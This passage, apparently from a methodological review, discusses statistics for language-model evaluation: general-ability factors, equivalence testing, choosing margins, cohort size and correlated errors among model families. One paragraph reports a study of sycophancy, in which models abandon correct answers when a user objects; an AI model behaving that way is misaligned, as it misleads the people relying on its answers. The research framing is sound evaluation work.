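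Individual models also score very unevenly across tasks. The small model dots.ocr scored 75.6 on transcribing text and 0.3 on extracting names, because it answers every request by describing the page's layout in its own format. This gap shows that a model can transcribe text without being able to follow instructions, but it is poor evidence about whether dots.ocr can recognize names.

### Adding size to the model

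Kearns analyzes the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, including detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. Kearns includes each model's size in the equations that explain these scores, instead of subtracting general ability from the scores.

Factor analysis, with its equation x = Lf + e, ignores size. The observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues relate abilities to the amount of computation used in training, separately for each model family, but treat principal components as the abilities. This leaves no room for error specific to one test, so a quirk in a test's wording can become part of an "ability". Kearns's structured capabilities model keeps the error term and adds a second equation for each ability f:

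f = w × log(n) + u

where n is the number of parameters, w is how strongly an ability rises with size and u is the part of the ability that size does not explain. Two models of the same size can therefore differ in ability. Kearns also transforms the scores to allow for lucky guesses and for the way scores flatten out near the top and bottom of the scale.

Ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, accounting for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an artifact of model size, and that the general ability Ilić and Gignac found is best explained the same way.

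The results support a weaker conclusion. When Kearns transformed the scores but left size out, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation split the dominant factor and size contributed almost nothing to the split. Size also explained less than half of the variation in the original factor, and controlling for size reduced the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. Most of that correlation must come from something else, such as better data or training.

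Measures of fit were also mixed. The model that included size did better on two criteria that penalize complexity, but the model without it did slightly better on measures of how closely each reproduced the data.

Kearns then tested how well the estimated abilities predict scores on a new task. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated abilities from the other 18, used the lowest 80% of scores on the remaining task to estimate how those scores depend on the abilities, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model did better than observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the average advantage came from one task. The comparison is much stronger evidence that size alone is a poor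 predictor than that either of the other two methods is better than the other.

Developers of the strongest models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu controlled for release date instead. Release date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor. Controlling for it lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from −5 to +33 percentage points, so there may have been no drop. Release date is also a noisy control, because strong and weak models can come out in the same week. Because later models are better, controlling for date also removes real progress along with anything else that changed over time.

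### How many dimensions current models need

Most recent studies find one large dimension but disagree about whether there are others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75% of the variance for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports one component that explains 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor explains almost 70%, and up to three factors are larger than random data would produce.

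These percentages depend heavily on the choice of models. In the invented data, the first component of finding and repairing explains 96% of the variance among all twelve models and 50% among the large ones. Sha and Zhao summarize such percentages as an effective number of dimensions, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of variance. For finding and repairing, this number is 1.1 among all twelve models and 2 among the large ones.

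On the Open LLM Leaderboard, six benchmarks had about 1.7 effective dimensions. When Sha and Zhao sorted the models by average score and looked at 500 at a time, the number was 2.65 among the weakest, fell to 1.40 among fairly strong models and rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They suggest that developers of the strongest models have different priorities in training.

The number of dimensions a study finds also depends on the rule for counting them. A common rule, parallel analysis, keeps a component only if it explains more variance than the corresponding component of random data. In Zhu's study, the twelve benchmarks have a total variance of 12. The first component explains 9.53 of this, which leaves 2.47 for the other eleven components. To pass, the second component would have needed at least 1.57, or nearly two-thirds of the remainder. A strong general ability therefore makes it hard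 for any narrower ability to pass this test.

Prediction is more sensitive to small dimensions. Zhu hid each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. Three factors explained 81% of the variance in the hidden scores, and a simple average explained 77%. The gain was small but statistically clear with the linear methods that fit the data best. It reversed with methods based on decision trees. The extra factors also helped predict the eight other benchmarks, so they are not evidence of a separate ability for professional work.

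Zeng and Papailiopoulos likewise found that two dimensions predicted hidden scores better than one or three. The first dimension orders models by general ability. The second separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web searches by agents. This second dimension may reflect what developers trained each model for as much as any natural division between abilities. Their method typically predicted a missing score to within 4.6 points, which is useful for deciding whether to run a test but too coarse to rule out a small specific ability.

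A second dimension can also come from the software around the models. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared eight models in the same harness (the program that gives a model its tools and instructions), and the first component explained 74% of the variance. When the study added results from other harnesses, that share fell to 67%, and the second component, which explained 10%, reflected the choice of harness.

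The highest figure comes from cybersecurity, where *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that one component explained 95% of the variance in ten models' scores on 23 tasks. This may be only weak evidence for a single cyber ability, because the analysis standardized the columns of a 23-by-10 table, which suggests that each column was a model. If so, the 95% mostly measures the extent to which the same tasks are hard for all the models. The models could be almost identical in that respect even if the top-scoring model changed from task to task.

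### Safety scores that follow capability

Researchers can also use general ability to check what a safety benchmark measures. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, is named after the practice of presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. It gives each model a capability score based on the direction in which models vary most, then calculates the rank correlation between these scores and the models' scores on the safety benchmark. A high correlation suggests that the benchmark mainly measures capability, while a low one suggests that it measures something else. A negative correlation suggests that more capable models are less safe by that measure.

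The method can identify a safety benchmark on which any stronger model would score higher, whether or not its developer had worked on safety. But a high correlation doesn't prove that safety and capability are the same trait, for the same reason that a correlation of 0.91 didn't prove it for finding and repairing. Developers may give their most capable models the most safety training. And a noisy safety test can have a low correlation with capability even if it measures only capability.

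## Testing for sameness, distinctness and independence

A result that is not statistically significant does not show that the true value is zero, because the data might be no more surprising if the true value were large than if it were zero. Yet researchers often conclude that two abilities are unrelated when the correlation between them is not significant, or that a model is equally good at two tasks when the gap between its scores is not significant.

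Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant result. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treated the result as a sign of no effect. Only 4% to 8% discussed the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. The first figure includes articles with mild wording such as "the groups were similar", which some readers would accept.

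Adding a calculation of statistical power does not solve the problem. In *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, Schuirmann (1987) examined how drug companies showed that two versions of a drug reach the bloodstream in equal amounts. They usually declared the versions equivalent if the difference was not significant and the study had an estimated 80% chance of detecting a difference that mattered. In Schuirmann's example, a difference of 20 units matters and a study observes a difference of 10. If the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 6, the versions pass. If it is 2, they fail, because 10 is then significantly different from zero. This method therefore makes equivalence harder to show when the same small difference is measured more precisely.

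### Two one-sided tests

Schuirmann favored a procedure that reverses the burden of proof. Researchers start by assuming that the difference is large enough to matter, and conclude that it is negligible only if the data reject that assumption:

1. Choose an equivalence margin m, the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Test whether the data reject a true difference of −m or lower.
3. Test whether the data reject a true difference of +m or higher.
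4. Conclude equivalence only if both p-values are below 0.05.

For an observed difference d with standard error SE, the two test statistics are

(d + m) / SE and (d − m) / SE

In large samples, the first has to be above 1.645 and the second below −1.645.

Suppose a model scores 75% on 2,000 questions on finding flaws and 73% on 2,000 questions on repairing them, and the margin is 5 points. The standard error is 1.39 points, so the two test statistics are (2 + 5)/1.39 = 5.0 and (2 − 5)/1.39 = −2.2. Both pass, and the larger p-value is about 0.015. With only 400 questions of each kind, the standard error is 3.1 points and the second statistic is −0.97, which fails. An ordinary test finds no significant difference in either case, so it doesn't distinguish a small gap from a poorly measured one.

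Researchers can get the same answer by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. They use 90% instead of 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, points out that running an ordinary test as well gives four possible outcomes. With a margin of 5 points, they might look like this:

| Observed gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Different from zero? | Equivalent? |
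|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | −0.3 to 4.3 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.4 to 4.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 1.4 | 5.7 to 10.3 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 3.1 | −3.1 to 7.1 | No | No |

A difference in scores can be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, reports that 12 models performed equally well in both languages, to within 10 points. Four of them differed significantly between languages, but by at most 4.8 points.

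The inconclusive result in the last row of the table may be the most common outcome in practice. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a language model and a compressed version that needs less memory. With a margin of 2 points, about 7% showed equivalence, 23% showed a significant difference and 71% showed neither. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and found no margin stated in advance for any of them.

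Narrow margins require many questions. If two models answer the same questions, the number needed for 80% power, when their true accuracies are equal, is

n = p × [(1.645 + 1.282) / m]²

where p is the share of questions that only one of the two gets right. For MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which p is typically 0.14 in Singh's data, a 2-point margin requires about 3,000 questions, and a 1-point margin four times as many. (Singh's own figure for 2 points is 2,164, but that formula uses 0.842 in place of 1.282, which doesn't allow for the need to pass both tests.) *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) applied a 2-point margin to 1,037 practice questions for the US law school admission test, but not to an official test of 77, which was too short.

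Equal scores are not evidence of a shared ability. In 145 of Singh's comparisons the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different sets of questions right. Equal percentages also mean little unless the tests are equally hard. Equal difficulty is a reasonable assumption for the same kinds of puzzle in two languages, but not for finding flaws and repairing them.

### A hypothesis for each claim

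Claims about correlations need to be tested in the same way, and each has its own hypothesis to reject. The numbers below are example margins, and the correlations are corrected for noise.

| Claim | What the data must reject | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| A model is equally good at both | A difference of m or more in either direction | Whole interval inside ±m |
| The abilities are distinct | A correlation of 0.9 or more | Upper limit below 0.9 |
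| The abilities are independent | A correlation of 0.3 or more, or −0.3 or less | Whole interval between −0.3 and 0.3 |
| The tests measure one ability | A correlation below 0.9 | Lower limit above 0.9 |

An interval from 0.4 to 0.8 would show that two abilities are distinct but related. An interval from 0.1 to 0.95 would support none of the three claims about correlations. A single trait can raise one propensity score and lower another, so researchers also have to reject correlations of −0.9 or less before calling two propensities distinct.

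Some claims compare two correlations, for example that vigilance correlates with reasoning but not with persuasion. Finding one significant correlation and one non-significant one does not show that the correlations differ. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compared two automatic measures, S and H, with people's ratings of whether a model's reasoning in two languages was equivalent. Only S was significantly related to the ratings, so the paper tested the gap between the two correlations directly. For English and Spanish the gap was 0.41, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.68. This is good evidence that S follows the ratings more closely than H does. It does not show whether H is related to the ratings at all, since the estimates are compatible with a moderate effect of H in either direction.

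### A worked case with 12 models

Suppose 12 models take two tests and their scores have a correlation of 0.30, with a p-value of about 0.34. This result does not establish that the abilities are independent.

To find the interval, researchers first have to deal with the fact that a correlation can't go above 1 or below −1, which makes chance errors lopsided. The statistician Ronald Fisher's transformation stretches the scale so that the errors are roughly symmetrical:

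z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The standard error of z is 1/√(N − 3), where N is the number of models.

- For r = 0.30, z is 0.31.
- For 12 models, the standard error is 1/√9 = 0.333.
- The 95% interval for z is 0.31 ± 1.96 × 0.333, or −0.34 to 0.96.
- Converting back to correlations gives −0.33 to 0.75.

This interval excludes 0.9, so if the tests are free of noise, the abilities are distinct by that standard. The interval is far from establishing independence. With 12 models, this method can never establish independence within ±0.3, because even an observed correlation of exactly zero would give a 90% interval from −0.50 to 0.50. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* notes that with small samples and narrow margins, the actual error rate of two one-sided tests for correlations differs from the intended rate.

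Correcting for noise removes the one conclusion that the data supported. If both tests have a reliability of 0.6, researchers must divide the correlation and its limits by √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.6. The estimate becomes 0.50 and the interval runs from −0.55 to 1.24. Because the upper limit is above 1, the data are compatible with a single ability, and they exclude only a strong negative relationship. To exclude a correlation of 0.9, both reliabilities would have to be above about 0.83. Even this assumes that the reliabilities are known exactly and that the 12 models are unrelated to one another.

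Studies of people can have enough participants to test for independence. *Thermal Perceptual Thresholds are typical in Autism Spectrum Disorder* included 142 people and used a margin of ±0.3, which gave it about a 95% chance of confirming a true correlation of zero. Among the adults alone, the chance was 47%.

### Choosing a margin

The best way to justify a margin is to point to a decision that depends on it. If scores follow a bell curve and two tests have a correlation of 0.3, a model in the top half on one test has only a 60% chance of being in the top half on the other. At a correlation of 0.9, the chance is 86%. A regulator who wants to skip the second test might find even 0.9 too low, because if scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, predictions of the second score from the first will typically be off by more than 4 points.

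Schuirmann wrote that experts in the subject should set the margin, "not \[...\] the statistician!" Researchers who evaluate language models have begun to give subject-based reasons for their margins. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a margin of 5 points for comparing eight models in one group, because the gap between that group and another was 30 to 48 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation and less than the typical disagreement between human raters. Both also report results for other margins, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the margin chosen.

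*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) is less convincing. It tested for equivalence within 5 points, but 5 points was also the smallest effect it would have counted as support for a rival explanation, so, as the paper acknowledges, a finding of equivalence is compatible with an effect of that size. The test also used only three averages per condition.

When no theory or decision gives a basis for the margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to test. This works badly for small cohorts. With 12 models and 80% power, the margin would be a correlation of about ±0.75, and few people would describe two abilities with a correlation of 0.7 as independent.

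Researchers should fix the margin before they see the data because otherwise they can always choose one wide enough to pass. Someone who has seen an interval from −3.1 to 7.1 points can declare that anything under 7.5 is negligible. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, argue that the margin strictly needs only to be independent of the data, and that setting it in advance is just the easiest way to guarantee this. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted an inhaled insulin as no worse than a rival treatment although the company had set no margin, because 0.4 percentage points was already the standard for insulins. *PRISM* (2026), which tested ways of steering language models, adopted a reviewer's suggested margin of 7 points after the results were in, and correctly labels that analysis exploratory.

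A margin fixed in advance can still be too wide. In two trials, the anti-clotting drug ximelagatran met the target of coming within 2 percentage points of the standard treatment's rate of strokes and similar events. An FDA committee later judged that margin too wide, and the agency refused approval, partly for that reason and partly because of possible liver damage.

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that researchers can rarely justify an equivalence margin objectively, and that a guarantee tied to an indefensible margin is worth little. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, reply that such subjectivity "is not a flaw", because stating and defending a margin lets others challenge it. The usual alternative, treating a non-significant correlation as evidence that two capabilities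 are unrelated, is no less arbitrary. With 12 models, any observed correlation below about 0.58 is non-significant, so a researcher who does this adopts a very lenient standard without defending it.

Koobs and Koning would report the tightest margin that the data support. For the 12 models, that is ±0.70 if the tests are noise-free, so readers who need ±0.3 can see that the study doesn't help them. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reported the tightest margin when testing what language models can report about their own computation. Some statisticians object that an identical repeat of the study would fail to confirm the reported margin half the time. Koobs and Koning answer that the margin is still useful because, across repeated studies, the true effect will exceed it at most 5% of the time. Reporting the tightest margin seems right for a published result that many people will use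 for different purposes. A company deciding whether to drop a test still needs to choose its own margin, and should do so before looking at the results.

### Bayesian alternatives

Bayesian methods start with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible values of the true correlation, and use the data to revise it. Researchers can define a region of practical equivalence, which is another name for an equivalence margin. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a rule under which they accept equivalence if the 95% most credible values all lie inside the region, reject it if those values all lie outside, and otherwise remain undecided. For the 12 models, if the prior makes every correlation from −1 to 1 equally likely, the probability that the true value lies between −0.3 and 0.3 is only a little over one half, so the result is undecided.

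A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio, like the one Davies used to weigh double dissociations. With the same prior for the alternative, the Bayes factor from the 12 models is roughly 2 to 1 in favor of a correlation of exactly zero, which is weak evidence. This result depends heavily on the alternative. If the alternative is a correlation of exactly 0.3, the Bayes factor from the same data is about 1.5 to 1 in favor of 0.3.

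Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, used both approaches to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They moved an instruction about the answer's format from the user's objection to the original question. Llama-3.1-8B then adopted the user's answer 5.1 points less often, and Qwen3-4B adopted it 0.7 points more often. Qwen3-4B's change was equivalent to zero within a preset margin of 4.5 points (p = 0.04), and the Bayes factor favored no effect by about 12 to 1. They also tested the difference between the two models directly, a test missing from many claims of dissociation. That difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and the effect on Llama-3.1-8B was only slightly larger than the 4.5-point margin, so the contrast between the models is suggestive at best.

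Some statisticians recommend Bayes factors because two one-sided tests seldom establish equivalence in small samples. In *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, Campbell and Gustafson (2021) repeated a simulation that had led to this advice, but adjusted every method to have the same maximum rate of false claims of equivalence. The Bayes factor, the region of practical equivalence and an improved version of the ordinary equivalence test then gave almost identical results, and two one-sided tests performed worse only when samples or margins were small. To keep false claims down to 5%, the Bayes factor needed a threshold of 4 to 196, depending on the scenario. The original simulation had used thresholds of 3 and 10, so much of the apparent advantage of Bayes factors came from a more lenient threshold.

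## How much a small cohort of models can show

Twelve models are too few to establish that two abilities are independent, and longer tests would not change that. The sample size for a claim about how two scores vary across models is the number of models. If researchers put 10,000 questions to each of the 12 models, they collect 120,000 answers, but the N in Fisher's formula is still 12. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) calls the mistake of counting the answers instead "pseudoreplication", the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert's term for treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from separate units.

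*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells an old thought experiment. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests people on them and gets significantly higher results for the nouns. Another picks different words and finds the reverse. Each may be right about the words they tested, but neither result supports a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. Two researchers who each test six models can contradict each other in the same way, even if they use thousands of questions. A company that only wants to choose among six particular models doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't need to draw conclusions about any others.

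Error bars based on test questions don't cover chance differences between training runs. *Chinese Decision* (2026) gives intervals for the differences between decision-making models of three sizes, and notes that these intervals reflect the choice of test questions but not how the results might change if the models were trained again from a different random start.

Rerunning the same questions helps even less than adding new ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that a model's repeated attempts at the same coding questions had correlations between 0.59 and 0.95, depending on the model. At those values, rerunning a test without limit improves precision only as much as adding 5% to 70% more questions.

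### How many models each claim needs

The smallest correlation that N models can detect with 80% power, at the two-sided 5% level, is the one whose Fisher value is

z = (1.96 + 0.842) / √(N − 3)

The threshold for significance is 1.96, and adding 0.842 gives an 80% chance of passing it. For 15 models, z is (1.96 + 0.842)/√12 = 0.81, which converts to a correlation of 0.67.

| Models | Smallest detectable correlation |
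|---|---|
| 6 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.79 |
| 15 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.49 |

With ten models, a true correlation of 0.5 would reach significance less than a third of the time. Cohorts of about this size are common in work on benchmarks. *BenchBrowser* (2026) used eight models to check whether benchmarks for the same ability agree, and *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 11 to compare the rankings from 15 benchmarks.

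To show that two abilities are distinct, the data have to reject a high correlation, such as 0.9, in a one-sided test. The number of models needed for 80% power is

N = 3 + [(1.645 + 0.842) / (z₀.₉ − z_true)]²

where z₀.₉ is the Fisher value of 0.9, which is 1.472, and z_true is the Fisher value of the true correlation.

- If the true correlation is 0.7, z_true is 0.867 and the gap is 0.605. The formula gives 3 + (2.487/0.605)² = 19.9, or 20 models.
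- If the true correlation is 0.8, the gap shrinks to 0.374 and the study needs 48 models.
- To show independence within ±0.3 when the true correlation is zero, both one-sided tests have to pass, so 1.282 replaces 0.842. The Fisher value of 0.3 is 0.310, and 3 + (2.927/0.310)² comes to 93 models.

By these figures, the 53 models that Desai and colleagues tested are enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.9, but not to establish independence.

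The calculations assume noise-free scores and independent models. More questions do help with the noise. If both tests have a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.7 appears as 0.56 and the bound of 0.9 appears as 0.72. These are closer together on Fisher's scale, so a study needs more models to tell them apart. Suppose a test of 100 questions has a reliability of 0.8:

| Questions per test | Reliability | Models needed to tell 0.7 from 0.9 |
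|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 85 |
| 225 | 0.90 | 45 |
| 475 | 0.95 | 31 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 20 |

Longer tests can therefore replace many models, but never bring the number below 20.

### Models as relatives

Independence between models is the less realistic assumption. Developers train on much of the same public text, start from one another's published models, and sometimes train a model on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, many of which were fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a small number of base models. Counting each entry as a separate model overstates the precision of the results and biases them toward the families with the most entries. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) used leaderboard data that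 included 58 or 59 Qwen models and about 20 models from each of four other families.

Models tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choices. Agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and about 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Shared training data may explain some of the similarity. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests it as one reason why the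 forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82.

Correlated errors do not translate directly into a smaller effective number of models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated that nine models from seven families, voting on the same questions, provided about as much information as two independent voters. That figure matters for a majority vote, but a mistake that all nine models make does not affect a correlation across them, because it lowers every score equally and the correlation depends only on how the models differ. The effective number falls when some models are much more similar to each other than to the rest, because each group of similar models then contributes little more than one model would.

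Developers' names don't reliably identify these groups. Nine of the 11 models in Qian and colleagues' study have Qwen ancestry, although the study describes the 11 as coming from four separate lineages. Two of those lineages are generations of Alibaba's Qwen, and a third consists of Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model. Some connections are not public. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no announced link between the two.

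Researchers can also infer how models are related from the models' outputs. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapted biologists' methods for building evolutionary trees to the outputs of 111 open and 45 closed models. The trees matched known relationships well, and the distance between models helped predict their benchmark scores. *LLM DNA* (2025) built a similar tree for 305 models, including close connections that the models' documentation may not mention. Trees like these could help researchers choose a more varied cohort or check the models' family labels. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) notes that labels taken from models' names miss fine-tuned versions with uninformative names.

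### Fifteen models in five families

Suppose a cohort has 15 models in five families of three. The statistician Leslie Kish worked out how much such grouping reduces the information in an average. For a correlation between two unrelated abilities, the equivalent formula is approximately

effective number of models = N / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ_A × ρ_B]

where m is the number of models per family and ρ_A is the correlation between members of the same family on test A, with ρ_B defined likewise for test B. If ρ is 0.8 on both tests, the effective number is 15/(1 + 2 × 0.64), or 6.6.

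| ρ on both tests | Effective number of models | Smallest detectable correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 6.6 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.96 |

If family members resemble each other on only one of the tests, the product is zero and nothing is lost. But researchers can seldom count on this, because families that are strong on one test are usually strong on others.

They can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole families:

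1. Draw five families at random with replacement, so that some may come up twice and others not at all.
2. Include all three models of a family each time it comes up.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two tests.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

To see the difference this makes, suppose that the three models in each family have identical scores:

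| Family | Finding flaws | Repairing flaws |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 55 |
| B | 55 | 45 |
| C | 45 | 55 |
| D | 45 | 45 |
| E | 75 | 75 |

The correlation across the 15 models is 0.83. If the models were independent, the p-value would be about 0.0001 and the 95% interval would run from 0.56 to 0.94. But there are effectively only five independent data points, which give a p-value of 0.08. About a third of the resamples contain no model from family E, and their correlations are scattered around zero, so the interval from resampling runs from about −0.67 to 1.

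The correlation depends on family E. It stays between 0.79 and 0.94 when any one of families A, B, C or D is left out, but is exactly zero when E is left out. A researcher could fairly report that family E is good at both tasks, but not that the two abilities go together in general.

Resampling becomes unreliable when there are few families, because it can only draw from the ones in the study. Didenko and colleagues cite a common rule that standard corrections for grouped data need about 50 groups. They warn that with 11 to 20 groups, tests at the 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) resampled its 16 families of datasets, but for its six families of algorithms it only left out one family at a time. That seems sensible, because leaving out one family at a time doesn't produce an interval that readers might trust too much.

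*Gold vs. Translation* (2026) used this check on 29 models from 17 families. The paper tested whether results on substitute tests, such as translated ones, predict results on tests written in the language itself. Four of the seven pairs of tests remained significantly related whichever family was left out. Two others were related in the full cohort, but this depended on which models were included. The seventh pair was never significantly related.

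### Which models a study includes

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, tested how the choice of models affects agreement between benchmarks, using dozens of benchmarks and more than 200 models. They measured agreement mainly with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of models two benchmarks put in the same order. When they drew small sets of models at random, agreement between the same two benchmarks had a standard deviation of nearly 0.25. Agreement between Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the number of models included.

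Agreement was also lower among models of neighboring rank than among models drawn from the whole range, as expected from range restriction. Two benchmarks can therefore agree closely on a set of 15 models but very little on the best five.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, and preferably more, drawn at random from the full range of sizes, architectures and training methods. They also recommend reporting agreement separately for groups of models close in rank. Choosing models this way reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.20. The standard deviation fell further, to 0.10, when they also compared each benchmark with an average of several others and judged its agreement against what is typical for such benchmarks.

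Ten models is a reasonable minimum for checking that a new benchmark roughly agrees with established ones, which was the purpose of the advice. It is too few for most claims that two abilities are distinct. With ten independent models and an observed correlation of 0.7, the 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.92, so the abilities could be weakly related or nearly identical.

Counting the same models more than once makes a cohort look larger than it is. Robinson and colleagues' 18 pairs of scores came from only six models. Treating all 18 pairs as independent gives an interval of −0.2 to 0.66 around their correlation of 0.28, whereas six independent pairs would give −0.69 to 0.89. The correct width is somewhere between the two, because each model's three pairs came from different settings.

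### Many pairs of abilities

A study of ten abilities has 45 pairs to compare. Suppose 12 models take noise-free tests of all ten, and every true correlation is 0.9. If distinct abilities must correlate below 0.9, no pair is distinct, but about two of the 45 will still pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the estimates were independent, the lowest estimated correlation would typically be around 0.63. A researcher who reports only that pair will seem to have found two distinct abilities.

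Dividing the 5% threshold by 45 prevents this, but telling 0.7 from 0.9 then takes 45 models instead of 20. Holm's correction, which *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) used for its comparisons, is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next smallest with 0.05/44 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

Whether a study needs to correct for multiple comparisons depends on its claim. A study claiming that at least one of three pairs is distinct needs the correction, because each extra pair adds another chance of a false positive. The correction is unnecessary if the claim is that all three pairs are distinct, since every test has to pass and adding pairs makes that harder. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, all three will pass only about half the time.

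The easiest safeguard is to name the pairs in advance. A researcher who names three can divide the significance threshold by 3 instead of 45, and then needs 28 models instead of 45. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of how well models predict the effects of changes in a company, shows how this can work with a small cohort. Before running the benchmark, it set its main criteria for agreement between its ranking of 12 models and their ranking on 33 real changes, and it marked the criteria it added later. The correlation was 0.92, but its interval reached down to 0.50. The study had required only that the interval exclude zero, which shows that the rankings are related but not that they are interchangeable. The drawback of registering pairs in advance is that any surprising pair becomes a hypothesis for another study.

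### Getting more from few models

Public collections of scores cover many more models than most researchers could test, but they have missing data. Lin and Lin gathered 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks, only 10.3% of the possible scores. If the gaps were random, two benchmarks would have fewer than four configurations in common on average. The gaps are not random, because developers choose which results to publish. Developers also use different methods, and in one check Lin and Lin removed 38 benchmarks with conflicting test procedures.

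The research group Epoch AI publishes correlations between pairs of benchmarks that have at least five models in common, and the median correlation is 0.73. When a pair shares only five models, an observed correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.98. Epoch AI warns about small numbers and selection, and adds that benchmarks covering many years of models tend to correlate more strongly with one another.

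Saved copies of a model from different stages of training, called checkpoints, are another easy source of data. *Chinese Decision* plots results for 14 checkpoints but states that those from one run "are not replicates". Checkpoints from one run share their data and random start, and most scores rise during training, so two unrelated abilities can have a correlation near 1 across them. Checkpoints are better evidence about timing, such as whether one ability appears long before another. Training again from a new random start gives a more independent copy, but it takes a full run, and the copies are still not fully independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of two models that differed only in their random start had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Experiments that change one ability within a model don't need a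 large cohort, but they answer a different question.

Hierarchical statistical models get more out of the data a study already has. Instead of one score per test, they use every answer to estimate each question's difficulty, each AI model's ability and each family's typical level together, so they can correct for noise and family resemblance at the same time. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) gives each family its own starting level and its own rate of improvement with size, and explains that leaving these out would make the intervals too narrow. Hardy and colleagues applied a hierarchical model to the Open LLM Leaderboard, with a separate effect for each contributor. Afterward, only one of the AI models in the top 1% was still there, though about 90% of those in the top tenth stayed in the top tenth. This is a good reason to be cautious about a double dissociation that rests on models with extreme scores.

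These methods require answers to individual questions, which collections such as Lin and Lin's do not contain. The methods are also easy to get wrong. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends a similar approach for comparing models and uses its own first attempt as an example of bad specification. A hierarchical model also can't provide information about AI models that nobody tested. For the 12 models with an observed correlation of 0.30, it could at best approach the interval that noise-free tests would give, which would still be wide.

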